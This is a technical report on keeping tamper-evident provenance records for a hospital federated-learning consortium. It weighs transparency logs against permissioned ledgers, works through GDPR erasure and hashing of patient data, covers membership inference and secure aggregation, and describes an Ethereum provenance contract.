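Sigstore is a free public service for signing software, and its transparency log, Rekor, records each signature. The current version uses a log that opened in October 2025. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, uploading takes a few seconds because the log batches entries, and the user gets an inclusion proof. Sigstore promised in that announcement to add built-in witnessing "soon", and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists it as a feature. Purdue University runs a monitor that checks whether the log remains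 append-only, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*.

The public Rekor log is a poor fit for the consortium because anyone can read it. The members could run the same software privately, but they should consider how Sigstore handles old records. It periodically starts a new log, freezes the previous one and no longer stores the signed statements. Users have to keep the statements and the proofs. That is reasonable for software releases, but the device maker may need its proofs until 2044, so it can't leave them with the service.

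SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a set of standards from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. Its central document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It generalises the logs that already record website certificates so that they can hold signed statements about any product. It was written with software in mind, but the format also allows a hospital to use it for a dataset.

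Registration has five steps. Hospital B signs its dataset description, or just a hash of it if the text is too sensitive to send. Its software then:

1. identifies itself to the transparency service, which runs the log;
2. submits the statement, so that the service can verify B's signature and the required fields;
3. waits while the service applies its registration policy, which might require every model to name a dataset;
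4. has the statement added to the log;
5. collects the receipt.

The service must register its policy and list of trusted keys in the log, and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. The auditor could then find out if the software company quietly relaxed the rules in round 6.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a registered statement can still be false. Hospital B can also register some statements and withhold others, so they advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service the reader trusts. They also note that the log may not list statements in the order they were signed. If B signed a description on 11 January and registered it on 20 February, the log is evidence only for the February date.

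The standard does not prescribe how a service protects its log. A service may use a consensus protocol, so either a permissioned ledger or a single company can issue SCITT receipts. The members could therefore agree on the format of their entries before deciding who will store them.

Some of the related standards work is unfinished. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the document on programming interfaces as still with the editors before publication. It also listed dozens of related drafts, many about recording the actions of AI agents and one about anchoring proofs of time in Bitcoin. Anyone can submit such a draft, so a vendor that claims to follow one is not necessarily following a standard.

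### The case for a shared ledger

The case for a ledger is strongest when rivals can't agree on an operator. Coin Center, a US organisation that advocates for cryptocurrency, describes blockchains as databases that several parties who don't trust one another can change directly, without a gatekeeper's approval. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) applies this to drug companies, arguing that a private ledger of permissions, data access and training steps lets competitors work together without trusting each other. It also argues that the ledger protects them from attacks through Owkin, which supplies the platform.

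Whoever controls additions to a record can do harm by refusing new entries, even without altering existing ones. Suppose Hospital A discovers that the software company's preparation program inverted 300 of the hospital's images and wants to register a correction. If the company controls the record, it could claim that the server was down or never reply. A transparency log would not reveal this, because it shows only the entries its operator added. On a permissioned ledger, Hospital A could submit the correction through its own node, and the other members' nodes could include it.

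Shared rules are another advantage of a distributed ledger. Bits on Blocks' *Avoiding blockchain for blockchain's sake* (2017) describes such a ledger as "confirm as you go", because the parties compare their results before storing them. With a log, an auditor might learn in December that the company broke the registration policy in March. That delay is tolerable for a dataset description, but much less so if each hospital is paid for every accepted round, since the wrong payments would already have gone out.

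A ledger also has no single point where someone can alter or destroy the record. A log's operator can't change old entries unnoticed, but it can switch off the server. The witnesses could then prove that the log had 52 entries, but they couldn't restore them. The software company might also go bankrupt or pass to a new owner whose interests the hospitals never considered.

Comegna, a legal scholar, proposes that blockchains could help regulators oversee the transparency of high-risk AI systems and could support data sharing through federated learning. She presents both as exploratory hypotheses, so they are ideas to test, not evidence that a ledger makes compliance easier.

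### The sceptics' answer

Few sceptics object to append-only records. Gerard (2018), in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a reply to Wüst and Gervais's paper of the same title, says such records deserve wider use but finds the "distributed" part largely superfluous. Programmers have for years used an append-only record in Git, which stores the history of Linux and many other programs. Git links versions by their hashes, and developers routinely copy the whole history. Gerard argues that almost every business arrangement has a central authority somewhere, so almost nobody needs a permissioned blockchain. He cites a World Food Programme system that ran on a private version of Ethereum with one user.

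Hinds and Torres-Arias faced the same choice when building Sigstore, and explain in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* why they chose a log. A public chain would have charged fees for a service they wanted to keep free, and every volunteer would have had to guard a private key. They could also reuse software that already handled millions of queries a day for website certificates. They concede that decentralisation is a clear advantage of blockchains, but add that permissioned blockchains often need central gateways to control access, and that many applications reach public ones through a few companies. They were defending their own design, and their points about fees and volunteers don't apply to five organisations with IT departments, but their point about gateways does.

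Contracts can also deal with most of the harms cited in the case for ledgers. The consortium's agreement could give the software company one working day to register any signed statement, and let a member send the statement to a second log if the company misses that deadline. Each member could download the full log every night, which would remove the danger of losing it. A ledger is still better for confirming statements before they are stored, but this matters only if the members need it.

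There is also a practical objection. Guidance from the Australian Government Architecture warns that central governance may cancel a blockchain's benefits. It also says that aligning data from separate organisations is the biggest challenge in any data-sharing project, and Gerard agrees that the real problem is usually the data and its formats. Whichever of the five arrangements they chose, the hospitals would have to agree on what "pneumonia" means and how to hash a DICOM file.

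Gerard goes too far in saying that people will "basically never" need a permissioned ledger. Ten competing drug companies are a much better test of that claim than an aid agency with one user.

### Ten drug companies: MELLODDY

MELLODDY was a three-year EU-backed project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in the body and in laboratory tests. Their main data covered more than 40,000 tests and about 20 million compounds, much of it secret and not yet patented. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the joint models were typically 4% better than a company's own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect.

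MELLODDY's platform ran on Substra, open-source software developed mainly by Owkin. In 2021 Owkin said that MELLODDY and HealthChain, a breast cancer project among hospitals, both used Substra on Hyperledger Fabric, a common framework for permissioned ledgers. Oldenhof and colleagues write that the orchestrator, which distributed the training tasks, could run either centrally or on a distributed ledger. They don't specify which mode MELLODDY's final runs used.

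This appears to match the situation the advocates describe, with rivals, valuable secrets and a supplier that nobody wanted to trust completely. Besides a ledger, though, the companies relied heavily on the tools sceptics favour, namely known members, audits and agreed procedures. Each company kept its data in its own cloud account. Owkin managed the central account that sent out the models, and another company, Kubermatic, managed the one for shared services. An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts went through the findings, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code.

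The project's own risk analysis also weakens the argument from distrust. Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that every participant would follow the training procedure, since a company that sabotaged the joint model would damage its own results most. They worried instead that a participant or the server might learn a rival's secrets from the updates. An attacker who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. A ledger does not prevent this kind of leak, which the partners addressed with secure aggregation and legal controls on who could join or leave during training.

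No published result isolates the ledger's contribution. The accuracy gains come from comparing joint models with single-company models, not a platform with a ledger to one without. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's summary of the project up to May 2022, contains the word "ledger" only in the project's full name, "MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY". A tamper-resistant history may still have helped persuade ten legal departments to take part. Owkin makes roughly that argument, but it was selling the platform, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

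Substra later dropped its ledger mode. According to Substra's *hlf-k8s*, the page for the code that set up the Hyperledger Fabric network, version 0.34.0 was the last Substra release to use that code, and the developers archived it on 5 February 2024. Substra's *Releases* lists the removal of all mention of the orchestrator's "distributed mode" from version 0.35.0 of the documentation. Neither page gives a reason, so the change alone doesn't show that the developers found ledgers unsuitable. It does show a risk to users, because a consortium that depended on that mode would have had to stay on an old version, maintain the code itself or move its records elsewhere.

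### What a review of deployments found

There are many research prototypes but little evidence from working systems. *SoK* (Kathia, Tasca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 peer-reviewed studies from 2020 to 2025 that combined AI with distributed ledgers. In 27 of them, the ledger supported the AI rather than the reverse, most often by recording data or coordinating training. None of the 53 reported deployment at production scale. One had reached a public test network, and most of the others ran in simulations or on small test systems.

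The review covers only published research, so it could miss systems that companies run without writing about them. MELLODDY was more than a laboratory demonstration, and Oldenhof and colleagues report that its platform ran in production for three years. Still, a vendor that calls ledger-based training records a proven technology should be able to name a customer that uses them. Kathia and colleagues add that the studies seldom measured how a ledger affected the performance of the whole AI system.

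### A decision procedure

Wüst and Gervais offer a flow chart of six questions, which many guides to blockchain projects repeat. The consortium can answer them in order.

| Question | The consortium's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need to store data? | Yes, the graph and its fields | Continue |
| Is there more than one writer? | Yes, all five members register items | Continue |
| Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? | Disputed | If yes, no blockchain; if no, continue |
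| Are all the writers known? | Yes | No need for an open chain like Bitcoin's |
| Are all the writers trusted? | No, each may one day want to shift blame | A permissioned ledger makes sense |
| Must the public be able to verify the record? | No | Restrict reading to members and auditors |

The result depends on the third answer. The software company is online in every round, so the hospitals could let it keep the record. But it also supplies the starting model and the list of participants, so it would be keeping evidence about itself. An outside hosting company would have less reason to cheat. The chart leads to a private permissioned ledger if the members accept neither company as record keeper, and to no blockchain if they accept either one.

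The chart's second question is whether there is more than one writer. Wüst and Gervais define a writer on a blockchain as someone who takes part in consensus, and they count a participant who only submits entries as a reader. If the hospitals send signed statements to the software company and the company adds them, there is arguably just one writer, and the chart ends there. The answer therefore depends on the design that the consortium is using the chart to choose.

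They also use the oracle problem to argue against ledgers for supply chains. If the people who report deliveries may lie, the record is worthless from the start, and if everyone is honest, an ordinary shared database is enough. The same reasoning would apply to the hospitals. But a hospital's honesty can change over time. Hospital B may describe its data truthfully in 2027, when it has nothing to hide, and want to change the description in 2030, when a patient is suing. A record that B can't alter would then be useful, even though it couldn't have prevented a lie in 2027.

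The chart's most serious gap, which Gerard noticed, is that it has no place for append-only records outside a blockchain, so members who can't fully trust an operator end up with a ledger. It needs another question between the third and the fourth: would the members trust an operator to keep the service running if outsiders could catch it cheating? If so, a witnessed transparency log is enough, unless members must approve each entry before anyone stores it.

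A transparency log is probably enough for the consortium. Its members have a contract, meet regularly and make few entries, and no payment depends on any single entry. A log with witnesses from outside the consortium also protects the notified body better than a ledger run by the members would.

In the talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda, a cryptographer who worked on the log for the Go programming language, asks what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. In the consortium's log, the entries would be signed descriptions of datasets, programs and models, with hashes. Only the five members could submit them. Each member would watch for entries in its own name, and the device maker would read every entry because it is responsible for the result. Google's *Transparent Logging* distinguishes between opening a log to all readers and opening it to all writers, and the consortium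 would do neither. The software company could run the log, with three universities as witnesses and a rule that two of them must sign.

The members should choose a permissioned ledger instead if they can't agree on any operator, or if they later decide to pay hospitals automatically for each accepted round. They should then publish the ledger's latest hash every month somewhere outside their control, so that an auditor can check the ledger against it. If they sign their entries in the SCITT format from the start, they can move the entries from a log to a ledger, or back, without asking each hospital to describe its data again.

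## Keeping personal data and trade secrets off a permanent record

A log or ledger that keeps every entry helps auditors but can make it harder to erase a patient's data. The patient who withdraws her consent after round 4 can also ask Hospital B to erase her two X-rays. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the hospital must do so without undue delay unless it has another legal ground for keeping them or an exception applies, such as a pending legal claim. Article 16 also gives her the right to have wrong data corrected.

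The hospital can easily delete the images from its archive. But if a log entry contains her name or diagnosis, removing it changes the top hash, and the witnesses will not sign the new one. The members of a permissioned ledger could agree to rewrite the block, but the chain would then no longer match any hash they had published elsewhere, and every other entry would be harder to defend.

### The European guidelines on blockchain

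The main guidance on this conflict is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB brings together the EU's data protection authorities, so its guidelines indicate how regulators will apply the GDPR, although they don't bind the courts. It adopted a draft on 8 April 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, very little changed between the two, so commentary on the draft is still mostly usable.

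The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to delete personal data. An organisation that cannot delete such data from a blockchain should not have put them there. The EDPB's basic advice is to keep personal data in the organisation's own systems and to record at most a proof that the data exist, in a form that becomes anonymous once the organisation deletes data held off the chain. Without such a design, the consortium may have to delete the whole blockchain, including all 52 entries, to comply.

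The advice applies to signing keys as well as the text of the entries, because a public key that can be linked to a person is personal data, and the transactions signed with it may be too. If Hospital B's head of radiology data signs with a personal key, her identifier stays in the record after she leaves. The hospital should sign with its own key and keep an internal list of who used it.

The lifetime of the chain is not automatically an acceptable retention period either. The device maker may need its file until 2044, so the members should agree on a date after which everyone deletes their copy. This is possible with five known organisations but not on a public chain.

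Corrections are easier. If Hospital B registered the wrong number of images, a later entry can cancel the first one. The EDPB accepts this method in some cases, even though the first entry remains visible. It would not be enough if the hospital had recorded a patient's name by mistake, because that correction requires erasure.

The EDPB prefers permissioned blockchains because they make it clearer who is responsible for what. It kept this preference despite objections in the public consultation (EDPB, 2026). A node that only checks the format and size of entries might not be a controller. Nodes on a public chain are sometimes controllers, and the EDPB encourages them to form a legal entity that can take on that role.

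The consortium's five members would set the rules of a shared ledger together, so they would probably be joint controllers of any personal data on it. If the software company instead runs a log on the hospitals' instructions, it is more likely to be a processor, which acts for a controller and needs a contract under Article 28 of the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, although parts of the guidelines don't.

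Each hospital must also explain in its data protection impact assessment why it needs a blockchain and why a less intrusive tool would not be enough. The EDPB recommends other tools wherever strong integrity isn't necessary, which gives the consortium another reason to prefer the log.

The EDPB's advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. In one passage it lists a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, among the better things to store on a chain. In another it advises against recording hashed personal data at all, without distinguishing keyed hashes from plain ones. The second passage concerns erasure requests, so the EDPB most likely means hashes that somebody could still link to a patient.

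### Guessing a patient number from its hash

Hospital B might think it could identify the patient in the log by the hash of her ten-digit patient number. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but nobody needs to. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and an attacker can hash them all and look for the one that matches. At a billion guesses a second, this takes

$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{9}} = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

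The attacker can also save the results and use them to look up every other patient number in the log. A longer hash wouldn't help, because the attacker guesses patient numbers, not hashes.

The remedy is to add a long secret random value to the number before hashing. With a value of 128 bits, even an attacker who already suspects which patient it is would have to try up to $2^{128}$ values to confirm it:

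$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{9}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{29} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{22} \text{ years}$$

The random value added to the data before hashing, called a salt, must stay secret. Password systems often store the salt next to the hash, which is enough to stop an attacker from reusing one table of results for many accounts. In the consortium's log, however, an attacker who could see the salt would need only ten seconds per patient to work out the data behind the hash.

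The bottom hashes of the image tree also need secret random values. Nobody can guess an X-ray, but if a patient moved from Hospital A to Hospital B and took her scan with her, A could hash its own copy and find out that she is now B's patient.

If A and B protect their hashes with different random values, they can no longer compare them to find scans that both hold. They could share one key, but then each could test its own patients against the other's list. It would be better to do the comparison once, before training, and keep the results out of the log.

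### For whom is a hash personal data?

The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). It then sent comments to an outside firm without having told the shareholders and creditors that it would.

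The Court held that such data are not always personal data for the recipient. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) notes, so the SRB couldn't rely on the firm's inability to identify them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data identically to the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

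Suppose Hospital B hashes an X-ray together with a secret random value and puts the hash in the log. B holds both the image and the value, so the hash is personal data for B. The device maker has neither, and if it has no reasonable way of getting them, the hash may not be personal data for it. With a plain hash, Hospital A could identify the patient by using its own copy of the scan, so the hash would be personal data for A too. In either case, B must tell its patients who receives their data.

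The software company may not benefit from the judgment even if it can't identify anyone. On the day it finalised the blockchain guidelines, the EDPB also adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Under the draft, data can be personal for the organisation that discloses them and anonymous for the recipient. But Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* highlights a large exception for processors, because the data they handle are judged from the controller's perspective. If the company runs the log on behalf of the hospitals, it should treat the hashes as personal data.

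The blockchain guidelines are stricter in tone, since the EDPB simply treats a keyed hash of personal data as personal data. The members should do the same for hashes of single images and patient numbers, because this takes less work than assessing every year whether each recipient could identify a patient.

The case for treating the top hash of Hospital B's image tree as personal data is much weaker. The hash covers 5,305 images, and someone who wanted to test whether one patient was among them would need all the other images or the lower hashes. The guidelines don't discuss hash trees, so this argument is not a settled rule. It fails for very small datasets, because a tree built only from one patient's images relates to that patient however many levels it has.

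The definition of personal data may also change, because the Commission's Digital Omnibus on data and privacy law covers the GDPR. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the Commission wanted the GDPR to apply only to organisations actually able to re-identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected, and Wiewiórowski warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept, as White reported.

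In their October position, the member states kept the current definition but would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier Council of the EU paper proposed doing this in a new Article 29a, partly by moving existing explanatory text into the body of the law. Parliament had not agreed its position by late October. A vendor that promises that hashes will soon fall outside the GDPR is relying on a proposal that the member states have rejected.

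### Remedies and what they leave behind

All the usual remedies leave something on the ledger after an erasure.

| Remedy | What the ledger holds | How the hospital erases a patient | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-ledger storage with a plain hash | Hash of the file | Deletes the file | A hash that anyone with a copy of the file can recognise |
| Keyed hash, or hash with a secret random value | Hash | Deletes the file and the secret | A hash that nobody can link to the patient, unless a copy of the secret exists |
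| Encryption and destruction of the key | The whole record, encrypted | Destroys every copy of the key | The whole record, unreadable until someone breaks the cipher or finds a key |
| Purgeable private data | Hash; selected members' nodes hold the record | Has each node delete the record | The hash, and any backups or exports that the purge missed |

All of these methods except encryption keep the data themselves off the shared ledger. Secret values work well for erasing individual patients if each image has its own value. For Hospital B's 5,305 images, 32-byte values take up about 170 kilobytes. Software often saves this space by deriving all the values from one master key. Deleting a single value is then pointless because anyone with the master key can compute it again, while deleting the master key would unlink every patient.

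When the patient withdraws, Hospital B deletes her two X-rays and their two random values, including from backups. It keeps the two bottom hashes for her images in version 1.0, because the proofs for neighbouring images need them. An auditor can still hash the other 5,303 images, insert the two leftover hashes and get the registered top value, but nobody can show any longer whether her images were in the dataset.

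The same gap could hide misconduct. Hospital B could delete 300 badly labelled images after a fault and claim that patients had withdrawn. It should therefore register the number of images erased each month and keep the erasure requests where an auditor can count them, for as long as the law allows. The entry shouldn't include patients' names or the exact day of each request, since staff might recognise a patient from the day.

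A cryptographic commitment is a stronger relative of the keyed hash. In a common version, the hospital turns a patient number $m$ and a random value $r$ into

$$C = g^{m} h^{r} \bmod p$$

where $g$, $h$ and $p$ are public numbers. For every possible patient number, some value of $r$ gives the same $C$. Once the hospital has deleted $m$ and $r$, even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from $C$. The weak point is on the other side. A future quantum computer might let the hospital find a second pair that also gives $C$, and so claim that it had committed to a different patient. For entries that must remain private longer than they must remain convincing, that is a good exchange.

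Encryption is the weakest way to protect personal data on a permanent record. The EDPB stresses that encrypted personal data are still personal data, and that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the chain lasts indefinitely. Anyone with a copy of the ledger could then read a patient's full report. A 32-byte hash carries much less risk because it is too small to contain an X-ray.

Some permissioned ledgers can store private data and later delete it. Hyperledger Fabric, for instance, can send a record directly to selected members' nodes and put only its hash on the shared ledger. The nodes delete the record after a set number of blocks or, in newer versions, on request. This suits dataset descriptions that only the device maker should read. But a short, predictable record needs a random value added before hashing, or the other members can guess the record from its hash. The ledger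 also cannot delete copies made outside it, such as in a spreadsheet at the device maker.

The safest and simplest arrangement for the consortium is for the log to hold top hashes, counts and descriptions of whole datasets, while everything about individual patients stays in the hospitals. Someone still needs to check the descriptions, because an entry like "one patient aged 17 with a rare lung disease" in the field for known gaps could identify a person without naming them.

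### Trade secrets

Companies have no right to erasure. The law protects a trade secret only while it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and an entry on a public chain can cause both conditions to fail. Confidentiality clauses let the owner sue over a disclosure but don't make the information secret again.

Even entries without secret content can be informative. If a drug company registers eight new versions of a dataset in a month after years of registering one a month, its rivals can guess that a project has become important. Descriptive names can reveal more. In MELLODDY, the ten-company drug project, partners removed the names and targets of their laboratory tests before loading data onto the platform. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, the platform identified each prediction task only by a column number, and each company kept its own list of what the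 numbers meant.

The consortium can take the same approach. The software company could register its preparation program as "program 7, version 2.3" with a hash, and explain to the device maker and the notified body what the program does.

### What model updates reveal

Model updates can cause a more serious leak because they look like meaningless numbers. Some published designs store updates on a blockchain so that everyone can check them. Anyone who obtains an update can attempt membership inference, testing whether a particular record was in the training data. A model often fits records it has trained on slightly better than others, and the attacker looks for that difference.

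This attack was over 90% accurate on a single company's update in MELLODDY. Oldenhof and colleagues focused on it because it is the simplest attack, and if it fails, harder ones, such as reconstructing whole training records, probably would too. The records were chemical compounds, so the accuracy for chest X-rays could be higher or lower.

An attacker needs the patient's X-ray to run the test, and would learn that Hospital B had trained on it. How much that reveals depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 X-rays, of which 10 were in B's dataset, and the attack is right 90% of the time for both groups. The attack finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so only one hit in twelve is correct. A hit is much stronger evidence if the insurer already has good reason to suspect that the patient went to B.

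Putting updates on a permanent record is dangerous mainly because attacks improve. An update that resists the attacks of 2027 will still be on the record in 2040, in five copies, when researchers have better methods. Recording only a hash of the update is much safer, since nobody can recover the update by guessing its millions of parameters. The hospital can keep the update itself and eventually delete it.

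Another defence is differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single record changes the result much. MELLODDY's partners rejected it because it reduced accuracy too much. Three hospitals with 1,023 pneumonia images between them might find the same, but they should test it before deciding.

### Secure aggregation and the loss of traceability

MELLODDY relied on secure aggregation instead. The parameter that the coordinator averaged in the first training round shows how this works. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number that one adds and the other subtracts. Let these numbers be 5.10 for A and B, 2.70 for A and C, and 8.30 for B and C:

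| Hospital | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 + 5.10 + 2.70 | 8.22 |
| B | 0.48 − 5.10 + 8.30 | 3.68 |
| C | 0.36 − 2.70 − 8.30 | −10.64 |
| Sum | 0.42 + 0.48 + 0.36 | 1.26 |

The random numbers cancel out, and a third of 1.26 is 0.42, the same average as before. (Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value gives no hint of its size. They also need a way to remove the masks of a hospital whose connection fails.)

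An attacker can still run the membership test on the sum. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, the attacker may learn that one of the participants used a certain record, but not which one, as long as everyone takes part in every round. That leaves a fair amount of doubt with ten companies but less with three hospitals, because Hospital A can subtract its own update and test what B and C sent together. If A and B cooperated, they could recover C's update exactly.

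The protection also weakens when a participant joins or leaves. If a record is detectable in round 6 but not in round 7, and only Hospital C dropped out in between, the record probably came from C. MELLODDY's risk analysis suggests a legal rule that participants may join or leave only in groups, but three hospitals can't form useful groups. The consortium's log makes the attack easier because it lists who took part in each round. Only members and auditors can read that list, but members are the most likely attackers.

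The consortium loses traceability in exchange for this privacy. If the shared model becomes much worse at recognising pneumonia in round 7, the software company sees only a bad total, and the log records only that A, B and C all took part.

The hospitals can recover some traceability if each one registers a hash of its unmasked update in every round and keeps the file. In a dispute, an auditor under a duty of confidentiality collects the three files, checks them against the registered hashes, averages the updates and compares the result with the shared model. If the average matches the model, the auditor can look for the faulty update. If it doesn't, at least one hospital sent something other than what it registered, but this check alone doesn't show which. The stored updates are also sensitive, so the hospitals should agree on when to delete them.

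Paying hospitals for their contributions becomes harder for the same reason. The standard measure, the Shapley value, averages how much each participant improves the model across every possible combination of participants. This requires seven models for three hospitals and 1,023 for ten companies. Oldenhof and colleagues consider the calculation infeasible in many practical settings. Even with three hospitals, three of the seven models would each come from a single hospital, and secure aggregation was supposed to keep such models hidden.

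### Erasing a patient from a trained model

Deleting the patient's two X-rays doesn't change the shared model. Every parameter after round 4 results from training on thousands of images, and no part of the model comes from hers alone. In *Enhancing Federated Learning Through Distributed Ledger Technology Integration*, Romandini (2025) writes that it is very difficult to isolate and remove one record's effect without retraining the whole model.

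Whether the consortium has to do so is partly a legal question. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so rounds 1 to 4 remain lawful if her consent was valid. The obligation to erase could still apply to the model if it contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that it counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. A classifier that returns one of four labels gives an outsider much less information than a chatbot does. But Hospitals A and C have all the model's parameters, so the members should run a membership test before calling it anonymous.

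The hospital is in a worse position if it never had the right to use the images. In a similar case, US regulators ordered Everalbum to delete its algorithms. Futurium's *Making Data Sharing Work in the EU* notes that the European Health Data Space Regulation, the EU law on sharing health data, offers no guidance for cases where unlawful data have already gone into a model. The paper warns that people may respond by discarding entire datasets or models. It recommends using provenance to find the affected data and machine unlearning to remove their influence.

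Machine unlearning covers methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The consortium has three options, and they look different in its graph:

- It can carry on with version 1.1 of B's dataset from round 5. Her influence will probably fade, but every later model still descends from version 1.0.
- It can start again from the original starting model, using only version 1.1. A search back from the new model never reaches her images.
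- It can apply an unlearning method to the current model. This is usually cheaper than starting again, but the result still descends from version 1.0, and somebody has to show that the method worked.

Only the second option removes her influence by construction. The log's record of the new training rounds, with their dates and dataset versions, can support a claim that the consortium did this, but a hospital could still have trained on the wrong folder. For the third option, the log can show which method the software company used and when, but not how much of her influence that method removed.

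Checking that a model has forgotten erased data takes tests. Romandini groups the usual measures by how completely the data's influence has been removed, how much computing the method needs and how much the model's performance drops. A common test runs a membership inference attack on the erased records and checks that it does no better than it would on a model never trained on them. This is weak evidence for a patient with only two images, because an attack that always answers "not in the training data" would be right about both. A better attack developed later might also detect images that this test missed.

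The test needs the images that Hospital B has to delete, so the hospital must run it before deleting them, within the time the GDPR allows. Otherwise, it cannot test her images.

Unlearning a whole hospital's data is easier to test, because there are 5,305 images to try instead of two. The consortium could need this if it excluded Hospital C for giving false information. Romandini's method is aimed at malicious participants and works by pruning, which means removing selected parameters from the model. He tested it on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, standard collections of tiny pictures of everyday objects and clothes, which are very different from chest X-rays. The Futurium text favours unlearning but describes the field as "still developing".

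Retraining the model at three hospitals after every withdrawal would be expensive, and the device maker might need a new assessment before it could sell the retrained model. A realistic plan is to stop using a patient's images as soon as they withdraw, delete the images and their random values, and retrain from the original model at fixed intervals, leaving out patients who have withdrawn since the last retraining. The hospitals should explain this in the consent form, including that models already in use will not change until the next retraining, and have their data protection officers approve the interval before round 1.

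## Writing datasets, training rounds and models to the ledger

Because patients' data stay in the hospitals, the consortium only has to write short entries, each containing a hash, a description and links to earlier entries. Two published systems show how software can write such entries automatically. Lüthi and colleagues designed one for files that pass between organisations. Lo and colleagues designed the other for training rounds, in which the data stay in place and only models move.

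### Registering a file and granting access to it

Suppose Hospital B supplies the device maker with 200 extra X-rays for testing the classifier, separately from the federated training. In the Ethereum system that Lüthi and colleagues built, B's software registers the file in three steps:

1. It packs the images into one archive and hashes it. The hash becomes the archive's identifier.
2. It encrypts the archive with a new secret key and uploads the result to ordinary online storage.
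3. It calls the smart contract's "addAsset" function with the identifier, the download address, a description and the identifiers of the archive's parents.

The contract records the caller as the archive's maintainer. It then writes one log record for the description, one for the download address and two for each parent, so that software can follow the link between an archive and its parent in either direction. Only the maintainer can add another download address or transfer the archive.

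An Ethereum contract can also keep data in its own storage, but Lüthi and colleagues chose logs because they are cheaper and anyone can search them. However, the contract can't read the logs, so a rule such as "every parent must already be registered" would need a second copy of the identifiers in the contract's storage.

To open the archive, the device maker creates a pair of keys and calls "requestAccess" with its public key. Hospital B's software detects the request and, if B agrees, encrypts the archive's secret key with the device maker's public key and calls "grantAccess". Only the device maker can decrypt the secret key, which it uses to open the downloaded archive. It can then hash the images and compare the hash with the identifier.

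The ledger now lists everyone to whom B gave the key. If a patient asks for erasure, B knows whom to notify. But Lüthi and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient can pass the key on, so the list may be incomplete. The contract also can't make anybody encrypt a file before uploading it, so confidentiality depends on every member's software following the same steps.

A worse problem for health data is that the encrypted key stays on a public chain for good. Someone who kept a copy of the encrypted archive could steal the device maker's private key in 2035 and open the archive, and B cannot withdraw the grant. The hospitals should hand over such keys outside the ledger and record only that they did so.

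Rebuilding the graph requires no transaction or fee. A program starts with one item, collects the log records that list its parents, and repeats the search for each parent until it reaches items with no parents. If it starts with the consortium's shared model after training round 1, it reaches the hospitals' original exports in three passes and finds 15 ancestors in all.

### The surgical-video case and its costs

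Lüthi and colleagues tried the contract on a project at the Technical University of Munich that trains software to recognise the stages of an operation from cameras and sensors in the operating theatre. The university registered the anonymised recordings, the unlabelled and labelled versions made from them, and the programs that produced each one. It split the labelled data and kept the test portion to itself. An outside data scientist requested access to the rest, received it and registered a model. The university registered its own model and then requested access to the data scientist's.

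Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas. The sender pays for each unit at a price quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). Registering the university's first program took 74,669 gas, and registering both the program that split the data and the resulting archive took 156,525. The researchers list costs for ten actions, which total $2.21. This excludes the outside scientist's granting of the university's request, which would add about 15 cents.

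The dollar figures don't follow from the prices given with them. Lüthi and colleagues state a gas price of one gwei and an ether price of $210, which gives

$$74{,}669 \times 10^{-9} \times 210 = 0.0157 \text{ dollars}$$

or 1.57 cents for the first program, but they report 15.7 cents. Every other row that lists its gas is also ten times too high. The likeliest explanation is a misprint in the gas price, which would have to be ten gwei to produce the reported costs.

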